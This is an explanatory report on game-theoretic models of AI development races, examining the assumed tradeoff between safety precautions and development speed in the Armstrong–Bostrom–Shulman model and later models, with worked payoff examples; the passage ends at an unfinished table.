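# The assumed tradeoff between safety effort and development speed in early AI race models

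## What AI race models assume about safety and speed

An AI race model is a mathematical description of several developers competing to be the first to build a powerful AI system. The developers may be companies, research teams or governments. Each decides how many precautions to take. A precaution is anything a developer does to make a harmful failure less likely, such as testing a system for longer or limiting what it can do. The modeler then works out what self-interested developers would choose and how likely the winner's system is to cause a disaster.

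The AI race models published between 2013 and 2018 assume that taking more precautions makes a developer slower or less likely to finish first. This report calls that assumption the tradeoff premise. The usual conclusion is that rivals will cut precautions to win, even when all of them would prefer that nobody did. The disaster they risk would harm everyone, including careful developers.

### Players, choices and payoffs

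Race models belong to game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game has players, choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome.

In a simple example, two laboratories each choose to be careful or hasty. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one is hasty, it always finishes first. A careful winner's system never causes a disaster, but a hasty winner's system causes one a fifth of the time. If a disaster happens, both laboratories get a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 10 and the other gets 2. (In a pure winner-takes-all contest, second place would get nothing.)

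The payoffs are averages over the possible outcomes. If both laboratories are careful, each expects half of 10 plus half of 2, or 6. If both are hasty, each expects four-fifths of that 6, or 4.8, because one case in five ends in disaster. If only one is hasty, it expects four-fifths of 10, or 8, and the careful one expects four-fifths of 2, or 1.6. The table lists A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
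|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1.6, 8 |
| **A is hasty** | 8, 1.6 | 4.8, 4.8 |

A does better by being hasty whether B is careful (8 against 6) or hasty (4.8 against 1.6), and the same is true for B. So both cut precautions and end up with 4.8 each and a one-in-five chance of disaster, although both prefer the top left cell, where each gets 6 and there is no disaster. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

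The bottom right cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Both laboratories would gain by changing together, but neither can bring that about alone, and each would have a reason to break a mutual promise to be careful. An equilibrium doesn't specify how the players reach it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of the models from this period, suggests one route, in which each team lowers its safety a little, the others respond with small cuts of their own, and this continues until nobody gains from cutting further.

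### Cost, prize and response

The reasoning behind the table combines three claims that people often make together. The first is that precautions slow the developer who takes them, which the example represents with the rule that a hasty laboratory always beats a careful one. The second is that finishing first is worth much more than finishing second, 10 against 2 in the example. The third is that rivals respond to each other's safety cuts with cuts of their own until little safety is left.

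Even when precautions lower a laboratory's chance of winning a large prize, skipping them may not be worthwhile. Suppose that, in the example, a hasty laboratory beats a careful one only 60 percent of the time. A careful laboratory facing a hasty one then wins 40 percent of the time instead of 50, and the prize is as large as before. If B is careful, haste raises A's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and each win is worth 8 more than a loss, so A gains 0.8. But haste also adds a one-in-five risk of disaster to every race that A wins, which lowers A's expected payoff by 1.2. A's payoff therefore falls from 6 to 5.6. If B is hasty, A gets 4.96 by being careful and 4.8 by being hasty too. Being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is the one where both take precautions.

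With these payoffs, haste becomes the better choice against a careful rival once it wins more than two-thirds of the time. Between about 62 percent and two-thirds, the game has two equilibria, one where both laboratories are careful and one where both are hasty, and which one comes about depends on what each laboratory expects of the other. A larger danger has a similar effect. If the hasty laboratory again always wins, but its system causes a disaster half the time, cutting precautions first is a mistake (5 against 6), while matching a rival who has already cut them is still worthwhile (3 against 1). The developers in these variants hold back out of self-interest, because the disaster would hit them too. An ordinary commercial race has no counterpart to this.

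Armstrong and colleagues' model also has such a region, where skill matters enough relative to risk-taking that teams keep full precautions if they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own.

A race can also end badly without any developer responding to its rivals. Suppose that four developers hold firmly to their precautions and a fifth never had any. If precautions slow development, the fifth has an edge, and the winner may well be careless even though nobody cut precautions. This effect is called selection, and it favors the least careful entrant. Reassurance or a trusted agreement might stop developers who cut precautions only because they fear each other, but a developer who never cared about the danger would need a different remedy. Verbal versions of the race argument often don't distinguish selection from response.

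### Where the premise came from

Economists studied races long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In the patent-race models of the 1980s, firms choose only how much to spend on research, more spending brings the discovery sooner on average, and the first firm to make the discovery gets the patent. The basic versions include no precautions and no accidents that harm the losers along with the winner, so the worst outcome is wasteful spending.

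In patent-race models, how rivals respond to each other depends on details such as when firms pay for research. Glenn Loury found in 1979 that each firm spends less on research as more rivals enter the race. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde got the opposite result in 1980 by having firms pay for research as they went along, instead of in one sum at the start as Loury had assumed. To turn a patent race into an AI race, a modeler has to add a choice of precautions and a rule for how precautions affect speed. That rule is the tradeoff premise, and the patent-race literature offers no evidence for or against it.

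Between 2008 and 2018, many writers asserted that AI developers can move faster by taking less care over safety. Few gave reasons, and the fullest explanations came before the first AI race model.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, argued both that safety slows development and that the stakes of finishing first are extreme. If the first system to pass some threshold of intelligence determines what happens to everyone afterward, somebody has to get that system right before anyone else builds one to a lower standard. His argument that safety slows development was technical. He wanted "Friendly AI", a system whose good intentions would survive repeated rewriting of its own code. He thought that the strongest techniques of the day, including neural networks, were a poor basis for it, and that friendliness could not be added to a finished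 design. A developer who insisted on safety might therefore have to redo decades of work that a careless developer could use. He added that cheaper computing power makes AI easier to build but no easier to build safely.

This argument assumes a very demanding definition of a safe system, but it doesn't require rivals to react to each other. Developers have since built systems from neural networks anyway and done their safety work on those networks, so the argument does not apply unchanged to current systems.

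In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) describes a dispute over regulating AI development. Some authors call for regulation to slow development and allow more time to make the machines safe, while others reply that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it. The two camps, as he describes them, disagree about whether slowing down is possible, but neither questions that safety takes time. A year later, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) cited that paper in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* when they warned of an arms race that might go to the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". They give no argument for the claim that a race could favor such competitors.

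Shulman and Armstrong (2011) give the most complete early argument in an extended abstract on a race between states toward an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems design their own successors at an accelerating pace. They make all three claims and give reasons for each.

They point out that a rival only a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind once the leader's intelligence explosion was under way. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. In an AI race, gaps of that size, or much smaller ones, might let the leader disarm everybody else.

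They give two examples of how faster AI development could make systems harder to control. More computing power would let AI systems run much faster than people or in very many copies, which would speed up progress but make it impossible for humans to supervise the work in detail. Systems that make decisions that quickly would also need very general decision-making methods, which would make their behavior harder to predict and constrain.

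On this account, the benefits of being first go to one state while an accident threatens all of humanity, so each state would have too little reason to hold back, "insofar as tradeoffs between speed and safety existed". The most optimistic or cavalier powers would also be the most likely to take the lead.

With that "insofar," Shulman and Armstrong are more careful than most later writers, and they present their examples as a first-pass analysis. Both examples are plausible for the decision they cover, which is how much computing power and freedom to give a system that can already do research. They don't show that a developer loses ground by testing its systems or paying for safety research in the years before such a system exists, when most of a race would take place.

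History provides little evidence on the response claim either, as Shulman and Armstrong acknowledge. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations made this look extremely improbable. The episode is therefore little guide to whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a serious risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Armstrong also said the full paper would include a game-theoretic model in which the danger depends partly on the "exchange rate between risk and development speed".

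### From argument to common knowledge

After 2013 the premise mostly appears in passing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the 2013 model, defended it in one line of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a team cannot spend on development what it spends on safety. This is true of any fixed budget, but the budget may not be fixed, and some safety spending may also help development.

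The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought the idea to a wider public. In an article about autonomous weapons, Future of Life Institute (2017) reported a widespread fear that countries with lower safety standards "could quickly pull ahead", but did not explain why they would. The Asilomar AI Principles, which the institute published after holding a conference in California in January 2017, include one on "race avoidance": teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This principle makes sense only if teams would otherwise gain by cutting corners, so it assumes that safety effort slows development and addresses how teams should respond. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, an article about the principle, Conn (2017) described the prize for companies as money, prestige and market power.

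OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, expresses concern about the late stages of development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It also assumes, without argument, that safety takes time. The Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to success first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A rival who believed that promise would have less to fear from being careful.

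In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh focused more on rhetoric about AI races than on the races themselves. They listed cutting corners on safety as one danger of an AI race and worried that describing AI development as a race could help start one. They also assumed a tradeoff between safety and speed. But if they are right about the rhetoric, how developers respond depends partly on what they believe about each other, and a false belief could do as much damage as a true one.

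Some recent work still states the premise as fact. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss competition between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They are skeptical of much of the usual story and doubt, for instance, that China is racing toward superintelligence. Yet they open their discussion of safety by stating that building AGI without regard for its safety is "faster and easier" than building safe AGI, citing only one unpublished paper from 2022 in a footnote.

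Read literally, the sentence is close to a truism, because a safe AGI is also an AGI, so the quickest way to build any AGI cannot be slower than the quickest way to build a safe one. The race models depend on a stronger claim, that each further precaution slows a developer enough to change who is likely to win. Hasty development fits the description "faster and easier" whether it beats careful development 60 percent of the time or every time, but in the game with two laboratories, only the second case gives a developer a reason to cut precautions.

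## The 2013 model: why rivals cut precautions

### Why safety would cost time

Most defenses of the tradeoff premise start from what safety work involves. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list collecting and curating data, testing the system, studying its likely effects on society and, in some cases, doing technical research to make it reliable. They argue that this work takes resources a company could have spent on building a less constrained system sooner. The argument is strongest for resources a company can't quickly buy more of, such as experienced researchers.

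A company that wants a safer product has fewer designs to choose from. Askell and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car with a capped speed and a company that turns down lucrative facial recognition work because the system might undermine civil liberties. These restrictions cost companies revenue, but that is different from finishing later. Some of the delay they describe follows from their definition of responsible development, which includes being willing to hold back a release until there is evidence that the system is safe.

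Some safety work may have to wait until a system is finished. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers a control method that depends on the details of the finished system. If designing and testing it takes six months, a team in a close race that stops to do this may lose its lead to a less careful one. He also considers a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Both figures are illustrations, not estimates. Bostrom also argues that if advanced AI arrives later, safety research, institutions and methods of coordination have more time to improve. But a developer who waits alone gives its rivals time to get ahead.

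In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an article on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) estimates how much longer it takes to develop an AI system that is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend. He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but takes enough care to have a better than one-in-four chance of success. He claims that the careful project would normally take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, it would take at least three years if the careless project took two, and at least twelve if the careless project took ten.

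He bases part of his case on other kinds of engineering. NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects, at what he says is 100 times the usual cost per line. Nobody can repair a space probe after launch, so engineers check it far more thoroughly beforehand. He gives similar examples from secure operating systems, hospital equipment and nuclear power. In his experience, a single demanding requirement, such as working properly the first time in conditions that nobody could test, commonly adds 50% to the length of a project. An advanced AI would have to meet several such requirements at once.

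He also describes where the time would go. Engineers can't tell in advance which part of a new system will fail, so they have to strengthen everything. Nobody knew, for example, that the part to reinforce in the Space Shuttle was the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. The careful project in the Arbital article builds a separate AI to inspect the main one and questions the main system at length before letting it act. People review the system's major actions, so the project can move only as fast as its reviewers. The project also can't rent computing power from Amazon, because it doesn't trust an outside company with its code.

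I find no weak step in the bare claim that all this would take longer than doing none of it.

The numbers are harder to accept. Yudkowsky offers the 50 percent from general knowledge, without sources, and the NASA figure measures cost, not time. He is right that people underestimate how long unfamiliar projects take, but the careless project would run late too. The main problem is that he compares two extremes, while a developer in a race usually chooses between somewhat more and somewhat less care. His comparison doesn't show how much time one more precaution would add.

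### The rules of the race

Armstrong and colleagues build a tradeoff between safety and speed into their scoring rule. In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe this as how quickly the team could develop the system without any precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

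The minus sign represents the assumed tradeoff between safety and speed. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, for every team and at every level of safety.

Once a team has won, its system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety matters, because if a reckless team caused a disaster first, the model would count that team as the winner. The payoffs are:

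- 1 for a team that wins and avoids disaster
- 1 − e for a team that loses to a rival whose system is safe
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster only has to hurt all the firms equally for the arithmetic to work, so it need not kill anyone. An accident might do this if it led governments to ban the technology completely.

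Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that goes from full safety to no precautions gains one point of score. If μ is 0.1, no two teams differ by more than a tenth of a point in capability, so even a small cut in safety can outweigh any difference in skill. If μ is 10, abandoning every precaution makes up only a tenth of the possible gap. (Halving the price of safety would have the same effect as doubling μ.)

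The remaining question is what the teams know when they choose. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium for three cases.

### No team knows any capability

In the simplest case, a team doesn't even know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013. Research groups knew their staff and resources, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed.

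Since all the teams have the same information and preferences, the solution is a single safety level that all of them would choose. Each team then wins one race in n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon), its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives the team an expected payoff of s, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing is worth es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.

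The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the races that the team would have won anyway. It wins one race in n, so this costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium, the gain and the cost are equal:

es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team chooses full safety.

In a two-team race with e = 1 and μ = 1, enmity is high enough that the loser gets nothing, so a team's expected payoff is its safety level times its chance of winning. If both teams take full safety, each expects 0.5. If one drops to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, it wins 59.5 percent of the time and expects about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive to cut. The formula puts the equilibrium at s = 0.5, where each team still wins half the time but expects only 0.25, half of what it would expect if both took full safety. Neither gains by cutting further, since a team that dropped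 to 0.4 would expect only about 0.24.

Teams stop cutting precautions because winning becomes less valuable as safety falls. An extra win is worth es, and when s is low, the winner will probably cause a disaster and get nothing. This is why the teams in the example stop halfway.

Adding teams also strengthens the incentive to cut precautions. The gain in the chance of winning, ε/μ, is the same however many rivals there are, but the expected loss, ε/n, shrinks as teams join. A team with 49 rivals would have won only one race in fifty without cutting precautions, so cutting them rarely ruins a victory it would have had anyway.

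### Each team knows its own capability

When teams know their own capability but not their rivals', strong and weak teams behave differently. Let x be a team's capability and s(x) the safety a team of that capability chooses. Assume that stronger teams still have higher scores after their precautions slow them down. A team with capability x then wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

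A team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes rivals that were slightly stronger. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, so the scores are closer together than the capabilities. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the cut is enough to overtake rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) stronger. The team's chance of winning rises by

ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′)μⁿ⁻¹)

Each extra win is again worth es. The cost is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, or ε(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain equal to the cost and canceling leaves

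e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′)

A straight line solves this equation. If s = ax, then s′ = a, and a must be 1/(en − e + 1). The equilibrium is therefore

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. The stronger team is more careful because it will probably win anyway, so extra risk would spoil many of its victories. The weaker team rarely wins, so it has fewer victories to lose by taking more risk.

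### Every team knows every capability

When all capabilities are public, only the two strongest teams matter. Call the gap between them Δ (delta), the leader's lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can match its score only by choosing s − Δ. Winning that way would give the runner-up an expected payoff of s − Δ, and staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

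The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is at least e. If it took more precautions than that, the runner-up would cut its own and overtake, and if it took fewer, it would accept extra risk for no benefit.

Suppose that e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could draw level by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, but its expected payoff would be 0.3 whether it won or lost, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the runner-up could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.35 from losing.

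In this equilibrium the leader always wins, but the runner-up stays just close enough to keep it under pressure. At full enmity the runner-up takes no precautions. This adds no danger in the model, since the runner-up never finishes, but it limits how careful the leader can be.

### How large the risk is

The overall risk of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all the capabilities that the winner, or the top two teams, might have. In the table, D stands for en − e + 1.

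| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/D | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)D) if μ < D; otherwise Dⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Every capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

These formulas give the following risks for six sets of values.

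| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

In every row, the most capable team wins, as it would if all the teams had chosen full safety, so the cuts only add risk. A binding agreement on full safety would therefore leave no team worse off, and the leader would gain from it even if everyone already knew who the leader was.

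### What knowledge does to the risk

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. For any values of n, e and μ where there is some risk, teams that know nothing are safer on average than teams that know their own capability or everyone's. A team without information has to choose one safety level for every situation. If it cuts precautions, it takes on extra risk even in races it would have won easily. A team with information can cut precautions only when doing so helps most, such as in a close race.

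Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the other values. At full enmity the two are equally dangerous as long as μ is no more than 1, which is why 67 and 83 percent each appear twice in a row in the table. The race then has the same mathematics as a sealed-bid auction. The winning team's safety level is its capability minus its score, just as a winning bidder's profit is the item's value to her minus her bid. By a standard result in auction theory, under conditions like these, the winner's average profit is the same whether or not the bidders know each other's valuations.

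The equality no longer holds when some leaders have a bigger lead than they need for full safety. The extra lead can't make them any safer, while leaders in close races still take risks. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is therefore higher with public information, at 42 percent compared with 33 percent without it. When enmity is lower and μ is small, public information can reduce the risk instead, as in the third row.

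When μ is large, private information is much safer than public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a team with private information takes risks only if its capability is low. For a weak team to win, all the others must be weak too, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public information, a disaster requires only a runner-up close behind the leader, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ.

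### What skill, enmity and numbers do to the risk

A higher μ lowers the risk whenever the risk is above zero. As μ approaches 0, differences in skill disappear, and the risk approaches 100 percent in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues thought the technology largely determines μ, but they suggested steering research toward approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

Because μ compares differences in skill with the cost of safety, an estimate of delay such as Yudkowsky's is not enough to predict a dangerous race. Suppose that full safety adds two years to a project, and that two teams with e = 1 would otherwise finish at some point in the same four-year period, with every date equally likely. Then μ is 2, and the risk is 0, 33 or 42 percent, depending on what the teams know. If they would otherwise finish within the same single year, μ is 0.5, and the risk is 75 percent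 without information and 83 percent with it. The delay is two years in both examples. (Yudkowsky's own careful project is far from full safety, since it might fail almost three-quarters of the time.)

Lower enmity also reduces the danger. With two teams and μ = 1, halving e from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk if the teams know nothing and lowers it from 67 to 42 percent if they know everything. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

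The model's formulas support the slogan less well when information is private. With two teams and μ = 1, halving enmity lowers the risk only from 67 to 56 percent, and the risk approaches 33 percent, not 0, as enmity approaches 0. Teams that hardly mind losing put almost all of their capability into safety, which leaves their scores very close together. A tiny cut in safety is then enough to overtake many rivals, so even a slight preference for winning can make the cut worthwhile.

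Adding teams usually increases the risk. At e = 1 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 50 to 80 percent without information and from 67 to 83 percent with public information. Extra teams make the race closer when information is public, since the top team's average lead with n teams is μ/(n + 1).

Private information is again an exception. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to a low of 3.1 percent with four. Each team takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals, but only weak teams take risks in this case, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. The risk then rises to 4.0 percent with five teams, 6.4 percent with six and 34 percent with ten. It approaches 100 percent as the number of teams keeps growing, as it does in the other two cases whenever there is any enmity.

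Armstrong and colleagues therefore favor encouraging teams to merge. They add that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and would require some way to make the new teams forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, safety lowers a team's score by assumption, so the results are not evidence that safety slows real developers down. They describe what would follow if it did. Even under that assumption, rivals don't always cut precautions. The winner's average safety reaches zero only in the limit, as μ approaches 0 or the number of teams grows without bound. Two teams without information keep full safety at any level of enmity if μ is at least 2.

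Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the model goes straight to the equilibrium instead of following the race over time. Real developers could become more careful as danger approached, or change course when a rival had a setback. In *A model of AI development*, an online discussion of the report, one commenter suggested a multi-round version in which each team's choices would reveal something about how it viewed its own abilities and the risks, but thought such a model might be too hard to solve.

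The model assumes that all teams feel the same enmity toward each other, though a real company might be content to lose to one rival and horrified to lose to another. It also excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

In the model, teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. A team that picks s = 0.8 knows that its system will have a one in five chance of causing a disaster. No AI developer has had such a figure. If teams had to guess, those that underestimated the danger would be more likely to win, and the winner's system would tend to be riskier than the winner believed.

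The zero-risk results occur because the teams in those cases choose s = 1, which the model defines as total safety. Another commenter in *A model of AI development* wrongly suspected that they came from an approximation in the mathematics. The doubtful assumption is that some practical amount of care would remove all risk. If the best available precautions still left a one-in-ten chance of disaster, every zero in the table would become at least 10 percent.

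One participant in the discussion objected that the model includes what a company gains by skipping precautions but not the harm to its reputation when customers learn of its accidents. Another replied that companies and governments can protect their reputations by hiding failures, as the Soviet Union did when it stayed silent in the first days after the Chernobyl accident. If reputation depended on real safety, it would partly offset the disadvantage of taking precautions in the model.

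When the report became a journal article in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues added a condition to the abstract. They wrote that the model points to ways of making AI development safer, "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

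## How later models write the tradeoff, 2018 to 2026

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score. Later modelers represent the tradeoff between safety and speed in other ways, and many of their findings depend on the form they chose. One of these models leaves safety out of the mathematics.

### A contest without a safety choice

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted to know how governments could influence the number of teams in a race, which the 2013 model takes as given. They describe the race as an all-pay contest, a competition in which every entrant pays for its effort and only the winner gets the prize. The prize is worth 1. A team that spends x against a rival that spends y wins with probability

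ax/(b + x + y)

Here a is the highest chance of winning the team could have with its technology, and b keeps its chance below a even if it has no rival. Each unit of spending costs the team c, which does not represent capability in this model. The two teams' chances add up to less than 1, so the race may end without a winner.

In the basic version, teams care about winning and only need to avoid an expected loss. Each therefore spends until its expected prize just covers its costs. Setting ax/(b + x + y) equal to cx gives

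x + y = a/c − b

The right-hand side is the team's competition coefficient. It is the highest combined spending by both teams at which this team still breaks even.

Suppose one team has a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, and its rival differs only in having a = 0.6. Their coefficients are 1.4 and 1.0. Once combined spending passes 1.0, the weaker team loses money on anything it spends, while the stronger team is willing to keep spending until the total reaches 1.4. The weaker team therefore stays out, and the stronger team spends 1.4 and wins with probability 0.7, which equals the cost of its spending (0.5 × 1.4). Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part in such a race, and that there are unlikely ever to be many of them.

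This depends on what the teams want, and Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that the teams' aims matter. If both teams in the example tried to maximize profit, both would compete, with the stronger spending about 0.40 and the weaker about 0.25.

No part of the contest represents safety. Each team chooses how much to spend, and its spending affects only who wins. Naudé and Dimitri's warning that competing firms may cut corners relies on the 2013 model, and their own mathematics neither supports nor contradicts it. Their example also ends with only one active team, so that team has no active competitor to pressure it into cutting corners.

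Their policy advice has the same gap. They recommend taxing AI, partly to reduce the prize. A tax that took a fifth of the prize would lower the stronger team's spending from 1.4 to 1.08 and its chance of success from 70 to 67.5 percent. AGI would become slightly less likely, but nothing in the contest model suggests it would be any safer.

Naudé and Dimitri treat a second prize, a reward for a team that falls short of AGI but produces something valuable along the way, as both a risk and a remedy. They argue that it would raise investment and make AGI more likely, which makes public control more urgent, yet they also propose it as a solution. The 2013 model offers some support for both positions. A second prize makes losing less painful, much as lower enmity does, and that reduces the danger. But it also attracts more teams, which usually increases the danger. Naudé and Dimitri's model can't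 show which effect is larger because it doesn't include the precautions teams take.

### A race in which unsafe developers move faster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) represents the tradeoff as a difference in speed. In each round of the race, a developer plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE developer pays a cost to take precautions and moves at speed 1, so it needs W rounds to finish. An UNSAFE developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, v, so it needs only W/v rounds. But it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds it played UNSAFE. An inspector may also catch it in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round. Developers share some market income during the race, and the first to finish gets a much larger prize.

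Han and colleagues study which behavior spreads in a population of 100 developers, rather than looking for a Nash equilibrium. The developers race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then repeat their rival's last move.

In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Let p be the chance that a fully unsafe developer suffers a setback, and scale payoffs so that a developer who wins alone at normal speed gets 1. Two safe developers get 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones get v(1 − p)/2 each. The factor v appears because payoffs are averaged over rounds, and unsafe developers collect the prize after fewer rounds. If only one developer is unsafe, it gets v(1 − p) and its safe rival gets nothing.

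Both developers are therefore better off being safe when

p > 1 − 1/v

Unsafe play continues to spread beyond that point. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the unsafe developer's two possible payoffs add up to 3v(1 − p)/2, while the safe developer's add up to 1/2. Safe play spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, the danger alone makes safe play spread. Between the thresholds, developers would do better if they were all safe, but unsafe play takes over. With a 60 percent risk, for example, two safe developers get 0.5 each, but one who switches to UNSAFE gets 0.6, and if both switch, they get 0.3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Han and colleagues argue that regulators should intervene in this range.

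Unsafe play can win even when the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 70 percent, a developer that switches to unsafe play against a safe rival lowers its payoff from 0.5 to 0.45. Unsafe play still spreads, because a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one.

Below 33 percent, unsafe play spreads and leaves everyone better off than safe play would. Han and colleagues conclude that enforcing safety in this range would be over-regulation because it would lower social welfare.

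Social welfare here means the developers' average payoff. A developer who suffers a setback loses its own earnings, and the model counts no other harm. Han and colleagues show that the zones stay the same in a short race if the developers share the setback, but this version also leaves out harm to people outside the race. A one-in-three chance of ruin may be acceptable in exchange for a 50 percent gain in speed if only the developer's own investment is at stake. The threshold would have to be much lower for an accident that injured the public.

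Neither threshold includes the money that precautions cost or the chance of getting caught. In a short race, precautions matter only because they take time, so an expensive precaution that caused no delay would barely affect the result.

Another assumption makes the dilemma zone much wider. When an unsafe developer suffers a setback, its safe rival still doesn't get the prize. Suppose instead that any developer who survives can collect it, and that setbacks happen independently. With v = 1.5, the two thresholds become about 58 and 59 percent, and the zone between them almost disappears. A careful developer could then profit by carrying on while a reckless one failed. (This is no help against a disaster that ends the race for both.)

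As more developers join a short race, the dilemma zone expands until safe play does not spread unaided at any level of danger. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer who is always unsafe, and that developer wins through the selection effect described earlier.

In a long race, the prize is so distant that market income matters more. Safe developers and those who copy their rivals now tend to take over, and the problem can reverse, with safe play spreading even though risk-taking would earn everyone more. In the main example, each pair of developers shares 4 units of income per round, and precautions cost each safe developer 1. Two safe developers therefore earn 1 each, while two unsafe ones who are never caught earn 2 each before setbacks, which is more unless the chance of a setback is above 50 percent. Han and colleagues find this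 reversal at some combinations of risk and inspection, and they suggest that regulators should then encourage risk. The same objection about harm to outsiders applies.

They also mention that the whole race might take longer if inspectors keep catching unsafe developers or if the public stops trusting AI, a possibility their model excludes. Carelessness would then slow development in some ways as well as speed it up.

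### Five forms of the same premise

More recent models represent the tradeoff differently. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, much as in a 2023 model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the amount of safety work is fixed, and companies can reduce the danger only by slowing down, which gives safety researchers more time to learn. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance toward a safety threshold that rises over time.

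| Form of the tradeoff | Model | What caution costs | What the form rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
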